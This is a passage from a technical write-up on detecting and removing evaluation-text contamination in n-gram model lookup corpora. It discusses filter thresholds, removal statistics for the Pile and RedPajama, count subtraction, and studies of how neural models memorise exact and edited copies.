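| Exact search, 50-character strings, 80% | About 45% found: "suspicious" | 100% found: "dirty" |
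| Big Friendly Filter, 80% | 35%: passes | 3%: passes |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 | 0.21: passes | 0.03: passes |
| Matching paragraphs | Passes if every paragraph has 20 tokens or more | Flagged if one long enough paragraph is intact |
| Any shared 13-gram | Flagged | Flagged |

Shortening the n-grams helps less than changing the threshold. In the edited copy, 60% of the 8-grams and 75% of the 5-grams survive, both below the 80% threshold. Shorter n-grams make almost no difference for the embedded passage, which is about 3% of the page at any n-gram length.

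### What the filter removed from the Pile and RedPajama

Liu and colleagues published the number of documents removed from each part of both corpora. The table shows the most relevant parts, with percentages recalculated from the counts.

| Corpus and part | Documents | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile training set, total | 210,607,728 | 1,296,376 | 0.62% |
| GitHub | 18,044,218 | 961,726 | 5.3% |
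| PhilPapers | 63,875 | 2,324 | 3.6% |
| Enron Emails | 926,132 | 18,236 | 2.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 32,333,654 | 136,914 | 0.42% |
| Common Crawl | 52,441,354 | 19,928 | 0.04% |
| Stack Exchange | 29,529,008 | 2,072 | 0.007% |
| RedPajama, total | 931,361,530 | 730,437 | 0.08% |
| GitHub | 28,793,312 | 614,259 | 2.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 29,825,086 | 40,086 | 0.13% |
| C4 | 364,868,892 | 53,195 | 0.015% |
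| arXiv | 1,558,306 | 213 | 0.014% |
| Common Crawl | 476,276,019 | 0 | 0% |

Two percentages in the original table do not match its counts. The table lists 0.4% for PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, but the counts give 3.6%. It lists 0.01% for RedPajama's Stack Exchange posts, but the counts give 0.13%.

The corrected Stack Exchange figure makes sense. The Pile and RedPajama contain almost the same number of Stack Exchange documents, but the filter removed about 19 times as many from RedPajama. The Pile's compilers had excluded their held-out posts from the training set, but RedPajama could still contain them.

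The filter appears to have missed many arXiv copies. If the Pile's compilers held out 0.2% of its arXiv documents, as they did overall, the validation and test sets contain about 4,800 of them. RedPajama has more than 1.5 million arXiv documents, which probably include most of the same papers, yet the filter flagged only 213. The Pile repeats some sources, so the 4,800 may include duplicates, but even if only half were distinct papers, the filter would have found fewer than one in ten. A likely reason is that the papers' source files were converted to text differently for each corpus, which can change formulas, citations and headings on every page. The prose between them may still match word for word, and an ∞-gram model can copy it.

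The zero for Common Crawl is harder to explain. C4 is also derived from Common Crawl, and the filter flagged 53,195 documents there. At the same rate, it would have flagged about 69,000 of the 476 million documents in RedPajama's Common Crawl part. Even without any leaked pages, a collection of that size should contain at least a few short documents that are almost entirely standard text also found in the evaluation sets.

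Liu and colleagues do not explain the zero, and there seems to be no published explanation elsewhere. The filter may have failed on this part of the corpus, or the researchers may not have run it there. Either would mean that copies remained in the largest part of RedPajama. This matters because adding RedPajama to the lookup corpus lowered the test perplexity of the combined model with Llama-2 70B from 4.20 to 3.95. More data should help even without copies, so the drop doesn't show that copies remained. Searching RedPajama's Common Crawl text for a few hundred held-out web pages from the Pile would probably settle the question.

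### False alarms

Filters also flag documents that are not copies of the evaluation text, most often because of shared boilerplate. If an evaluation file opens with the Apache licence, the single-13-gram rule flags every corpus document with the same licence. The 80% rule flags fewer, but it still flags a file that is almost all licence. The Big Friendly Filter also pools the n-grams of all evaluation documents, so a page built from standard phrases can reach 80% without resembling any single evaluation document.

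Magnusson and colleagues note that their rule tends to remove long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. If an evaluation document quotes one paragraph of the speech, the filter removes the full speech from the corpus.

Short evaluation texts are prone to accidental matches. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their dirty test questions by what the corpus contained:

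| Content of the corpus | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer as in the test | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in ordinary prose | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Superficial match only | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The superficial matches came from very short questions. For example, the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appears in an unrelated list of sentences in DCLM-baseline. Such false alarms were rare, at 1 to 3%, but this rate is for exam questions. It may well be higher for long web documents, because they contain more boilerplate.

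The difference between the first three rows matters for exams, where researchers score the answer. If they instead score an n-gram model on every token of the question, the model has text to copy in all three cases.

Several filters try to reduce false alarms by ignoring text that is likely to recur. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) first deletes known boilerplate patterns. It also ignores any n-gram that occurs in both the test questions and the practice questions of the same benchmark, since such phrases probably belong to a template. For web documents, a researcher could similarly ignore n-grams that occur in thousands of corpus documents, but the filter would then miss genuine copies of the evaluation text if that text was a widely republished news story.

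Nguyen and colleagues also lowercase the text and remove very common words such as "the" before they form 13-grams. The filter can then find copies that differ only in capitalization or common words. However, each 13-gram also covers a longer stretch of the original text, so an edit to a less common word breaks matches over more of the text.

### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Some recent filters are better suited to edited and embedded copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, used a tool called decon from the Allen Institute for AI. Decon builds an inverted index, which lists the benchmark items that contain each n-gram, and looks up the n-grams of every training document. It scores the overlap for each match, giving rare n-grams more weight to reduce the effect of common phrases, and requires a closer match for short items.

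The K2-Horizon team increased the n-gram length from the default of 5 tokens to 8, so a match needs a longer overlap. That should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the tool more likely to miss edited copies. Most of the matches the team removed were nearly exact copies, and 172,000 had a score of at least 0.95. This could mean that edited copies are rare or that the tool finds fewer of them.

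The same ambiguity affects any low count. *FLUX* (2026) reports that decon flagged 243 of about 62 million documents and describes the remaining data as "contamination-free". The count shows only that few documents scored above the chosen threshold.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that measures how many of a test question's n-grams appear in a training sample, so it can find a verbatim question inside a much longer text. A separate measure compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, to find reworded questions. A language model then classifies each of the most suspicious pairs as a copy, a paraphrase or a harmless similarity. It rated about 3% of these pairs as severe contamination.

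The filter in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) also checks both wording and meaning. It searches for exact matches and shared 8-grams, then for passages with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The developers exclude pairs above 0.95 on the grounds that exact matching has already found them. But a long passage with two or three changed words could score above 0.95 without being an exact match, and then only the 8-gram search could find it.

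Searches by meaning matter less for the n-gram baseline than for the neural model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tested standard filters on semantic duplicates, training texts that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. A 13-gram rule removed 6.1% of the duplicates of competitive programming problems from Codeforces and 0.1% of the duplicates of basic Python exercises. MinHash combined with a 13-gram rule removed less than 0.1% of either group. These are poor results for filtering neural training data, but an ∞-gram model gains little from a paraphrase because it can copy only exact wording.

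These newer filters mostly protect benchmark questions, which are short. A researcher would need to cut longer evaluation documents into passages first, because a 300-token excerpt from a 1,000-token document would contain only 29% of the document's 13-grams and could fall below the threshold. One workable rule would be to flag any corpus document that contains at least half of the 8-grams in a 300-token evaluation passage. This rule would find a passage embedded in a page of any length. It would also find edited copies if the changes were evenly spaced and at least 16 tokens apart. It would still flag licences and other boilerplate, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches.

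Applying several rules also shows how much a count depends on the definition of a copy. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes an audit of samples from four corpora against 12 benchmarks. The researchers repeated a 13-gram scan under several published rules, including the 80% criterion from Llama 2. After removing the matches, they scanned new samples and found none left. A clean second scan confirms that the removal worked, but it cannot detect copies that the rules miss.

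Planted copies are a better test of what a filter misses. The Nemotron developers evaluated their pipeline on contamination they had created. A researcher with an n-gram baseline could take a few hundred evaluation documents, change one token in every 20, 50 or 100, and paste some of the results into long web pages. They could then measure what share of the copies the filter flags for each kind of change.

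## Deciding what to remove and from where

Whether to remove the documents that a filter flags depends on what the baseline is meant to measure. A researcher should remove every copy of the evaluation text when measuring how well counting predicts new text, but should keep every copy in a neural model's training text when measuring what the model could have gained by counting that text.

### Two questions, two lookup corpora

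Nobody has copied a newly written text yet, so a predictor has no copy to look up. An evaluation document stands in for such a text, so the lookup corpus should resemble what existed before the document was written. Leaving even one copy in the corpus defeats this purpose, because the predictor could look it up.

This argument does not cover all shared wording, because some of it is the natural quotation that Liu and colleagues mention. New articles quote old speeches and new programs begin with old licences, and a predictor could complete these passages from older text. Removing that text makes the baseline look worse than it would be on new documents.

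Many of these cases can be decided by working out which text copied the other. If an article from 2019 quotes a speech from 1963, other pages with the speech are fair evidence. A blog post from 2021 that quotes the article's own words is leakage. Dates help to tell the two apart, although a crawl date shows only that a page existed by then.

One reason to keep copies is that the neural model may have learned from them. Suppose it predicts a passage well because its training data held ten copies. If the researcher deletes all ten from the lookup corpus, the ∞-gram model fails on that passage, and the gap between the models looks like evidence of something beyond counting, even though counting would have given the same predictions from the same text. A test of whether the neural model does more than count therefore needs a lookup corpus that matches the training data document for document,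 as it does in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

The lookup corpus should repeat text as often as the model's training data did. Suppose a context occurs four times in Wikipedia, always followed by "river", and six times elsewhere, always followed by "bank". If each occurrence counts once, "river" gets a probability of 0.4. But the Pile repeats Wikipedia about three times, so for a model trained on it, "river" followed the context in 12 of 18 cases, and the matching probability is 0.67. That difference is enough to turn a miss into a hit on the agreement score. Likewise, if the developers removed the evaluation text before training, it should be missing from the lookup corpus too.

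Liu and colleagues used their filtered corpus for both kinds of question. Besides scoring human-written text, they gave neural models the first 50 tokens of Pile validation documents and measured how often the ∞-gram model agreed with the continuations. Larger models produced text with slightly longer matches, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of more verbatim copying from training data. But two of the model families they tested, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the unfiltered Pile. If GPT-J reproduced a document that the filter had removed, the measurement missed the copying because the lookup corpus lacked the source. The removed documents were also the ones most similar to the prompts. The full Pile would have suited this question better.

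A researcher can also run the comparison on the full corpus and again with the copies removed. If agreement falls from 55% to 47%, the copies account for eight percentage points. The two figures measure different things, so a paper should report them separately.

### How much of a flagged document to remove

The table shows how much each method deletes from the earlier example, a 10,000-token web page that includes a 300-token test passage. It assumes about four tokens for every three English words.

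| Unit of removal | Tokens deleted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 10,000 | Deletes 9,700 tokens of other text |
| Passage of up to 256 words | About 340 or 680 | Can miss a copied run that a boundary splits |
| Paragraph | About 300 | Keeps a paragraph with too many edits for the filter |
| Matched span | 300 | Leaves fragments between the matches |

Deleting the whole document is the safest choice when most of it is a copy. If the document is a revised version of an article, for example, this also removes passages that a filter can't match but that still help the ∞-gram model. Deletion discards the most uncopied text when documents are long, such as the 40,000-token textbooks that Tao and colleagues removed.

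In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a 1.4-trillion-token collection for retrieval-based language models, which look up related passages and place them in front of a neural model's prompt. They split every document into passages of at most 256 words and decided separately whether to remove each one. For perplexity tests, they removed a passage if it shared a run of at least 32 tokens with the text to be predicted, or if the Jaccard similarity of the two was at least 80%. One part of the appendix gives the run length as 13, but the main text and the list of settings both give 32.

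Such a rule can miss copied text that crosses a fixed passage boundary. For example, a copied run of 62 tokens can straddle two passages, with 31 tokens in each, and both passages then pass. Overlapping passages would prevent this.

Deleting only the matched words keeps the most text but leaves more of the copy behind. If a copy has an edit every 20 tokens and the rule deletes shared runs of at least 13 tokens, it deletes the 19-token runs and leaves the edited words. If the edits are ten tokens apart, it deletes nothing. This method can also create phrases that nobody wrote, because the words on either side of a cut become adjacent. Inserting a document separator at each cut prevents this.

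For the new-text question, a reasonable compromise is to delete the whole document when the copy makes up most of it, and otherwise to delete the matched span plus some margin on both sides, as in the kNN-LM experiment.

### Cleaning the corpus or dropping test items

A researcher can drop the test items that have copies in the lookup corpus instead of cleaning the corpus. This is quick and doesn't change the index, but the remaining items may not represent the original test set. Dropping the quarter of the Pile's validation documents that share a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set would probably remove much of the code and legal text. A lower score on the rest could then be due to the changed mix of text as well as the missing copies.

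The loss also varies between test sets. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports the share of items with at least one 13-gram in a sample of each training corpus. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, the share was under 0.3% in every corpus. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, it reached 11.25% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The paper points out that a match with the passage cannot reveal the answer. That is a good reason to keep the items in a test of accuracy, but an n-gram model scored on every token would still copy the passage.

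Cleaning the corpus keeps the test set intact, so the results stay comparable with other papers. It takes more work, and every new evaluation text requires another pass over the corpus. It also doesn't help with a neural model that has already been trained on copies of the test text.

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, models trained on documents whose word frequencies resembled those of the benchmarks beat models trained on randomly chosen documents. Leaked test questions could have explained the advantage, so the paper tried both remedies in separate tests.

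- They dropped 161 of 36,934 test questions that shared a 13-gram with DCLM, the source corpus. The advantage went from 4.13 to 4.16 percentage points for the smaller models and from 3.11 to 3.16 for the larger ones.
- They removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, or 0.13% of 630 million documents. They then selected documents again and retrained the smaller models from scratch. The advantage was now 3.40 points.

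The fall from 4.13 to 3.40 is probably noise. It is calculated from four training runs, and the accuracy of the randomly selected arm alone had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across training seeds. Most of the fall came from that arm, which improved by 0.51 points after the removal. Leakage therefore explains little or none of the advantage.

The audit's finding that removing leaked documents made no difference to neural training does not justify leaving an n-gram baseline's lookup corpus unfiltered. The audit measured the average accuracy of neural models, which a few leaked documents may hardly affect. In an ∞-gram model, removing a single document can change the probability of a correct token from 1 to 0.

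For an n-gram comparison, it is best to clean the lookup corpus first and to drop test items only where cleaning is impossible.

### Exempting frequent phrases

Some filters keep documents that share only common phrases with a benchmark. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) checked about 155 million English web documents for runs of 8 to 13 tokens that also appeared in a benchmark, before translating the documents into 36 languages. They treated a document as a copy only if the matched runs occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. The check flagged 34,969 documents, which the paper reports as 0.0002% of the total, but the counts give about 0.02%.

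They then trained two small models, one with the flagged documents and one without, and found no consistent difference on five benchmarks, so they released the corpus unfiltered. But the experiment was a weak test, because those five benchmarks accounted for less than a tenth of the matches. Two-thirds were with BoolQ, which was not among the five.

The exemption makes sense for new text, because a phrase that appears in many unrelated documents will probably appear in the next one too. But a phrase can also have a high raw count because it comes from a single document that was widely copied. If 50 websites carry the same news story, every run of words in it occurs at least 50 times. The rule exempts all 50 copies, and the ∞-gram model can reproduce the story word for word.

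Counting groups of near-duplicate documents instead of single occurrences solves most of this problem. The 50 copies of the story form one group, which is below the threshold of ten, so the filter removes them. A software licence appears at the top of thousands of different programs, which form thousands of groups, so the filter keeps it.

### When a filter removes too much

A strict filter can lower the baseline's score even on text that nobody has copied. Suppose it deletes every document that shares an 8-gram with the evaluation text. No 8-gram from the evaluation text is left in the corpus, so the longest possible match is seven tokens. Whenever the ∞-gram model finds a seven-token match, it gives the correct next token a probability of 0, because that token would complete one of the deleted 8-grams.

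The same holds for any length k. If the rule deletes every document with a shared k-gram, the effective n can never exceed k, and every prediction with an effective n of exactly k is wrong. The predictions with the longest matches, normally the most reliable, become the worst. For example, under a 5-gram rule, a 5-gram model without backoff would predict no tokens correctly.

This matters because matches of this length are common. In the filtered sample of Liu and colleagues, the median effective n was 7, so an 8-gram rule would have cut off or made wrong a large share of the predictions. A 13-gram rule does less damage but still makes every prediction with an effective n of 13 wrong. Their 80% rule avoids this problem because one shared 13-gram is rarely enough to delete a document.

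Natural overlap is also common enough that a rule deleting documents for one shared 10-gram would remove many of them. By the figures from Merrill and colleagues, a new document of 1,000 tokens contains about twenty 10-grams that already occur in the Pile. The rule would delete every document with any of those phrases, although none was copied from the new text. Many would be on the same subject or in the same genre, and so would be the most useful part of the corpus for predicting the new text.

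Shao and colleagues measured how stricter filtering affected a retrieval-based model with Llama-2 7B. Perplexity was lowest with no filter, higher with the 32-token rule, and higher still when they removed every passage that shared a run of eight tokens. They note that runs of eight often occur in passages that are not near-copies. Retrieval still lowered perplexity under the strictest rule, so related passages helped even without long shared runs. An ∞-gram model would probably lose more from strict filtering, since it cannot use paraphrases.

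The experiment can't show how much of the rise in perplexity came from removing copies and how much from removing ordinary related text. A researcher could measure the second effect alone by using evaluation documents that have no copies in the corpus, after reading their longest matches to confirm this. Filtering the corpus against these documents should leave agreement almost unchanged. If agreement drops, the filter is removing legitimate evidence.

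### Subtracting counts instead of rebuilding the index

Rebuilding a suffix array for over a trillion tokens takes days, but removing documents from an n-gram model doesn't require it. The researcher can keep the full index and subtract the counts that come from flagged documents:

P(w | c) = (count(c followed by w) − flagged count(c followed by w)) / (count(c) − flagged count(c))

Suppose a context occurs 12 times and token A follows it 10 times, so A has a probability of 10/12, or 0.83. Nine of the occurrences are in flagged documents, all with A next. Subtracting them leaves three occurrences, one with A next, so the probability falls to 1/3, or 0.33, which is below the 0.5 mark for agreement.

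If all 12 occurrences of the context were in flagged documents, the subtraction would leave zero and the ratio would be undefined. The model would then have to back off again by dropping the first token of the context and subtracting the counts for the shorter one. If the shorter context occurs 40 times, 15 of them in flagged documents, 25 remain. If A follows five of those, its probability is 0.2. The program must therefore apply the ∞-gram stopping rule to the reduced counts. If it looks for the longest match in the full index and subtracts only afterwards, it will often divide zero by zero.

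The program can get the flagged counts in two practical ways. It can check the position of every match against a list of flagged documents, which works well for rare contexts but is slow for a context with millions of occurrences. It can also use a second index that contains only the flagged documents and subtract its counts from those of the main index. Liu and colleagues similarly add the counts from separate indexes to search several corpora together.

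The second index can be small. If the 1.3 million flagged documents in the Pile's training set are of average length, they contain about 2.2 billion tokens, and their index needs about 16 gigabytes. The index of the filtered Pile takes up about 2.5 terabytes.

Subtracting the counts in a second index, built from the removed documents, gives the same result as rebuilding the original index without them if both indexes use the same tokeniser and the same text, including every repeated copy. A document that matches several evaluation texts must be subtracted only once. Negative counts always mean there is an error, as do probabilities that don't add up to one when the end of a document counts as a token.

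When a span is deleted, a context that ends just before the cut stays in the corpus but loses its next token, so the probabilities add up to less than one. Treating the cut as the end of a document restores the total. The program also has to subtract any match that runs across a cut, because that match no longer exists.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* uses a simpler form of subtraction to select training documents. It subtracts each document's word counts from the corpus totals, without recounting the corpus, and calculates how much closer the remaining word frequencies would be to the benchmark's. It counts only single words, so it has no contexts to shorten. If a count falls to zero, it replaces the zero with one.

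Subtraction also allows a separate correction for each evaluation document. A conventional filter removes the copies of all evaluation documents at once, so the score on one document suffers when text that only resembled another is removed. With subtraction, the program can remove just the copies of the document it is scoring. This is fairer for a test on new text, because copies of the other evaluation documents are ordinary background text when that document is scored. The program needs to know which evaluation document each flagged document matches, which the Big Friendly Filter doesn't record.

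### Filtering after retrieval

Shao and colleagues found another way to avoid cleaning their whole corpus. They wanted to test many versions of MassiveDS, and removing duplicates from 1.4 trillion tokens just once would have needed 1.5 terabytes of memory and 933 processor-hours. So they searched the unfiltered collection first. For each test query they retrieved the 1,000 most similar passages, removed copies of the test text and duplicates from that list, and gave the neural model the top three that remained.

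They prove that, for exact duplicates and copies of the test text, filtering the top 1,000 passages and keeping the best three gives the same result as searching a cleaned collection. The search scores each passage independently, so deleting one doesn't change the scores or relative order of the others. If at least three of the 1,000 survive the filter, no passage ranked below 1,000th could rank above the best three. The proof also requires the filter to always make the same decision about the same passage.

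Filtering near-duplicates after retrieval can give different results from removing them from the whole collection beforehand. Suppose two almost identical passages rank 2nd and 1,100th for a query. If the researchers had removed duplicates beforehand, they might have kept only the passage ranked 1,100th. When they filter after retrieval, the search never returns that passage, so the one ranked 2nd stays. The final three passages still contain no near-duplicates of each other, but they may differ from the three the search would have returned from a deduplicated collection.

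The proof does not extend to n-gram counts, because a probability depends on every occurrence of the context. In the subtraction example, nine of the 12 occurrences come from flagged documents. A program that retrieves only the ten occurrences whose surroundings are most similar to the evaluation text will probably get the nine copies and one other. After filtering, only that one is left, so the estimate for A is either 0 or 1 instead of the correct 1/3.

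Part of the idea still works for an ∞-gram model. When a context has at most a few hundred occurrences, the program can open every matching document, decide whether it is a copy, and subtract it on the spot. This is exact because it covers all the matches. For a frequent context it can skip the check, provided that copies are few. If f of the N occurrences are in flagged documents, subtracting them changes the probability by at most:

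f / (N − f)

With 10 flagged occurrences among 10,000, the change is at most about 0.001. The bound is of little use for text with thousands of copies, which needs a full subtraction.

### Repeats within the lookup corpus

A lookup corpus can contain many copies of a page unrelated to the evaluation text. These copies don't reveal any answers, but they change the probabilities. Suppose a context occurs 12 times. It is followed by A in ten mirrors of one page, and by B on two other unrelated pages. The raw counts give A a probability of 0.83. If the ten mirrors count as one page, A's probability falls to 0.33 and B's rises to 0.67.

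A published corpus can contain many duplicates even after deduplication. Shao and colleagues found numerous duplicates in their search results from RedPajama. Its compilers had removed duplicates only within each shard, a separately processed part of the corpus, so copies in different shards remained.

Whether repeats should count only once depends on how they arose and what the counts are for. For predictions about new text, mirrors and repeated crawls of an unchanged page should count once, because the author chose the words only once. But if 1,000 programmers each put the same boilerplate licence at the top of a new program, the repeats are evidence that a future programmer may well do the same. Merging near-duplicate documents preserves this evidence as long as the programs below the licence differ, but deleting repeated strings would destroy it. For a comparison with a neural model's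 training text, every repeat should be kept, as many times as it appeared in training.

The choice affects perplexity less than the example might suggest, at least in retrieval. Shao and colleagues found that removing duplicates had a negligible effect on perplexity but helped their model answer factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. When duplicates were left in, larger collections brought smaller gains, probably because copies of one passage filled more than one of the three places in the prompt. An n-gram model has no such limit, but a page with ten copies counts ten times as much. The extra weight affects only contexts with several possible continuations.

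The order in which a researcher removes near-duplicates and filters for test overlap can change which documents remain. Suppose the corpus holds an exact copy of an evaluation document and an edited version that the overlap filter misses. If the researcher removes near-duplicates first and keeps the exact copy, the filter then deletes it and neither version remains. The edited version stays if the researcher keeps it instead, or if the filter runs first. Shao and colleagues point out more generally that steps can run in any order if they judge each document alone, but not if they compare documents with each other.

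A better procedure for the new-text question is to group near-duplicates first and run the overlap filter on every member. If the filter flags one member, the researcher removes the whole group. This also removes edited versions that would have passed the filter on their own but are similar enough to an exact copy to be grouped with it. Groups can grow too large when pages share a template, so the researcher should read a sample of pages from the largest groups before deleting them.

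## When the neural model was trained on the same copies

Removing the copies from the lookup corpus stops the n-gram baseline from using them, but it does not undo their effect on a neural model already trained on them. That effect is also harder to predict. An ∞-gram model can reproduce a passage from a single copy, while a neural model's gain depends on how many copies there were, when they appeared in training, how large the model is, and how much other text it was trained on.

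### How many copies a neural model needs

In an ordinary model, the effect of copying is hard to separate from the nature of the copied text. A software licence, for example, is both very common and easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each passage would appear. They assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies to each of a set of book passages, invented biographies, exam questions and other texts. Their base corpus was DCLM-baseline, from which they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the chosen texts.

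They then trained models in pairs, one on the base corpus and one on the same corpus with the copies inserted. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text totaled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not reduce the models' general ability.

One of their tests compares the model's loss, its average negative log-probability per token, on inserted passages and on passages with zero copies. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen passage from the other group. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

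| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a single copy, the best of the four detection methods that Wei and colleagues tried scored 0.58, barely above chance.

A rough conversion shows what these scores mean for perplexity. If the losses in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then:

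score = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the difference between the group averages, in standard deviations. For the book passages, d is 0.14 after one copy and 0.88 after 16. Suppose the standard deviation between passages is 0.3 per token. Then one copy lowers perplexity on the copied passage by about 4%, and 16 copies lower it by 23%. If 5% of the evaluation tokens come from such passages, perplexity on the whole text falls by 0.2% with one copy and 1.3% with 16. In the earlier example with the same share of leaked tokens, one copy in the lookup corpus lowered the combined model's perplexity by 10%.

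With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that how well a model memorises a text depends on the text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Five copies in the larger corpus have the same relative frequency as one in the smaller. A larger corpus doesn't stop an ∞-gram model from using a copy, because the copy is still the longest match.

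Larger models also memorise from fewer copies. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on all tasks, so the largest neural models probably gain the most from leaked text.

To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six smaller models with the copies included during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with copies throughout. The number of copies in the training data is therefore not enough to work out how much a neural model gained from them. N-gram counts do not depend on the order of the documents.

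For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss after four copies, but it reproduced significantly more text word for word only after 16. A comparison based on perplexity is therefore likely to detect leakage at fewer copies than one based on verbatim output.

### Copies with small edits

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy teaches a neural model compared with an exact one. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and kept about half of them out of training. For each remaining passage, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered copies into a public-domain book. They then trained existing models further on 100 such books, 8.8 million tokens in all.

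They scored each model by how well its loss separated the inserted passages from the rest, as in the Hubble test. They also trained models on exact copies only, with between one and ten copies of each passage, to find the number of exact copies that gave the same score. If that number is ν, the value of one altered copy is:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The numerator and denominator of ρ both exclude the one exact copy that is always present. In one run with ten tokens replaced in each altered copy, the score matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or 0.60. Over five runs, ρ averaged 0.65.

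According to the paper's summary, altered copies contribute "as much as 0.8 of an exact duplicate". That figure is right for copies with five of their 100 tokens replaced, for which ρ was between 0.78 and 0.80 depending on the detection method. But 0.8 is not an upper limit, since copies with one replaced token had a ρ of about 0.9. With more edits, ρ falls quickly.

The next table compares these results for GPT-Neo 1.3B with the earlier estimates for an ∞-gram model. The middle column shows how much of the gain in agreement from an exact copy remains when the model has a single edited copy instead. It assumes that the edits are evenly spaced and that recovery takes eight tokens after each edit.

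| Tokens replaced | ∞-gram model: share of the gain kept | Neural model: ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5 in 100 | 51% | 0.78 |
| 10 in 100 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 50 in 100 | None | 0.19 |

The two columns measure different things, but they show that edits hurt the ∞-gram model far more than the neural model. An edit breaks the ∞-gram model's match, whereas a neural model can still use the words before the edit. When Shilov and colleagues inserted ten random tokens after every 20 tokens of a passage, ρ was 0.70, compared with 0.48 when they scattered the same 20-token pieces through the training text. The model had therefore learned some connections across the random tokens. They suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a neural model weigh each earlier token separately, learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they did not test this.

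Several edited copies help the ∞-gram model more than one does. Suppose the lookup corpus holds nine copies, each with a different random 5% of its tokens replaced. When the copy with the longest match reaches one of its edits, the prediction is wrong, but at the next token another copy usually has a long match. Agreement would be around 95%, compared with about 74% for one copy with evenly spaced edits.

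Paraphrases had much less effect on the neural model. Shilov and colleagues asked three language models to reword the passages, and ρ ranged from 0.13 to 0.34. ρ was highest for the paraphrases that kept the most wording. Those from GPT-4o shared 29% of their 4-grams with the original, and those from Llama-3-8B shared 8%. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which often destroys the meaning, still gave a ρ of 0.43. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens and only a little on shared meaning.

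That may not hold for larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Shilov and colleagues also warn that their models were small (the main ones had between 1 and 3 billion parameters) and that they studied continued training, not training from scratch.

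ρ is relative, so it does not measure how much a model gains in total. After ten exact copies, the detection score was only 0.61 for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, but nearly perfect for one with 2.7 billion. The ρ curves were similar, with the small model's slightly higher. Ten copies are also far more concentrated in 8.8 million tokens than in a web corpus. A researcher can use ρ to convert edited copies into an equivalent number of exact ones, but then needs results like those from Hubble to judge the effect of that many exact copies.

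This conversion can change the count substantially. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, looked for altered versions of the duplicated sequences in the Pile. Almost 30% of those sequences had at least one version with four or fewer tokens replaced, and 10% had as many altered versions as exact copies. Counting only exact copies therefore understates how often models were trained on some passages in the Pile.

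Deduplication leaves many such versions behind. The later study examined SlimPajama, a version of RedPajama whose compilers had removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. For sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times, Shilov and colleagues estimated that the corpus held another 4,000 versions within 14 edits. They chose these sequences for their high frequency, so a typical evaluation document will have far fewer versions. One source of these versions was a set of Wikipedia articles on French communes that repeat a template with different names and figures.

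### When a near-duplicate counts as training text

These results make it hard to call a neural model's training data clean if only exact copies have been removed. Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 how often searches for near-duplicates and for exact copies give different results. They searched the training sets of four standard datasets for near-duplicates of validation examples and, separately, for exact runs of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the validation text.

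| Dataset | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens in an exact run of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| One Billion Word benchmark | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| English Wikipedia (Wiki-40B) | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The second column counts examples and the third counts tokens, so they can only be compared roughly. The relative gap between them is largest for the One Billion Word benchmark, because its examples are single sentences and 90% of them are shorter than 50 tokens. RealNews has the highest rates because many sites carry the same news article.

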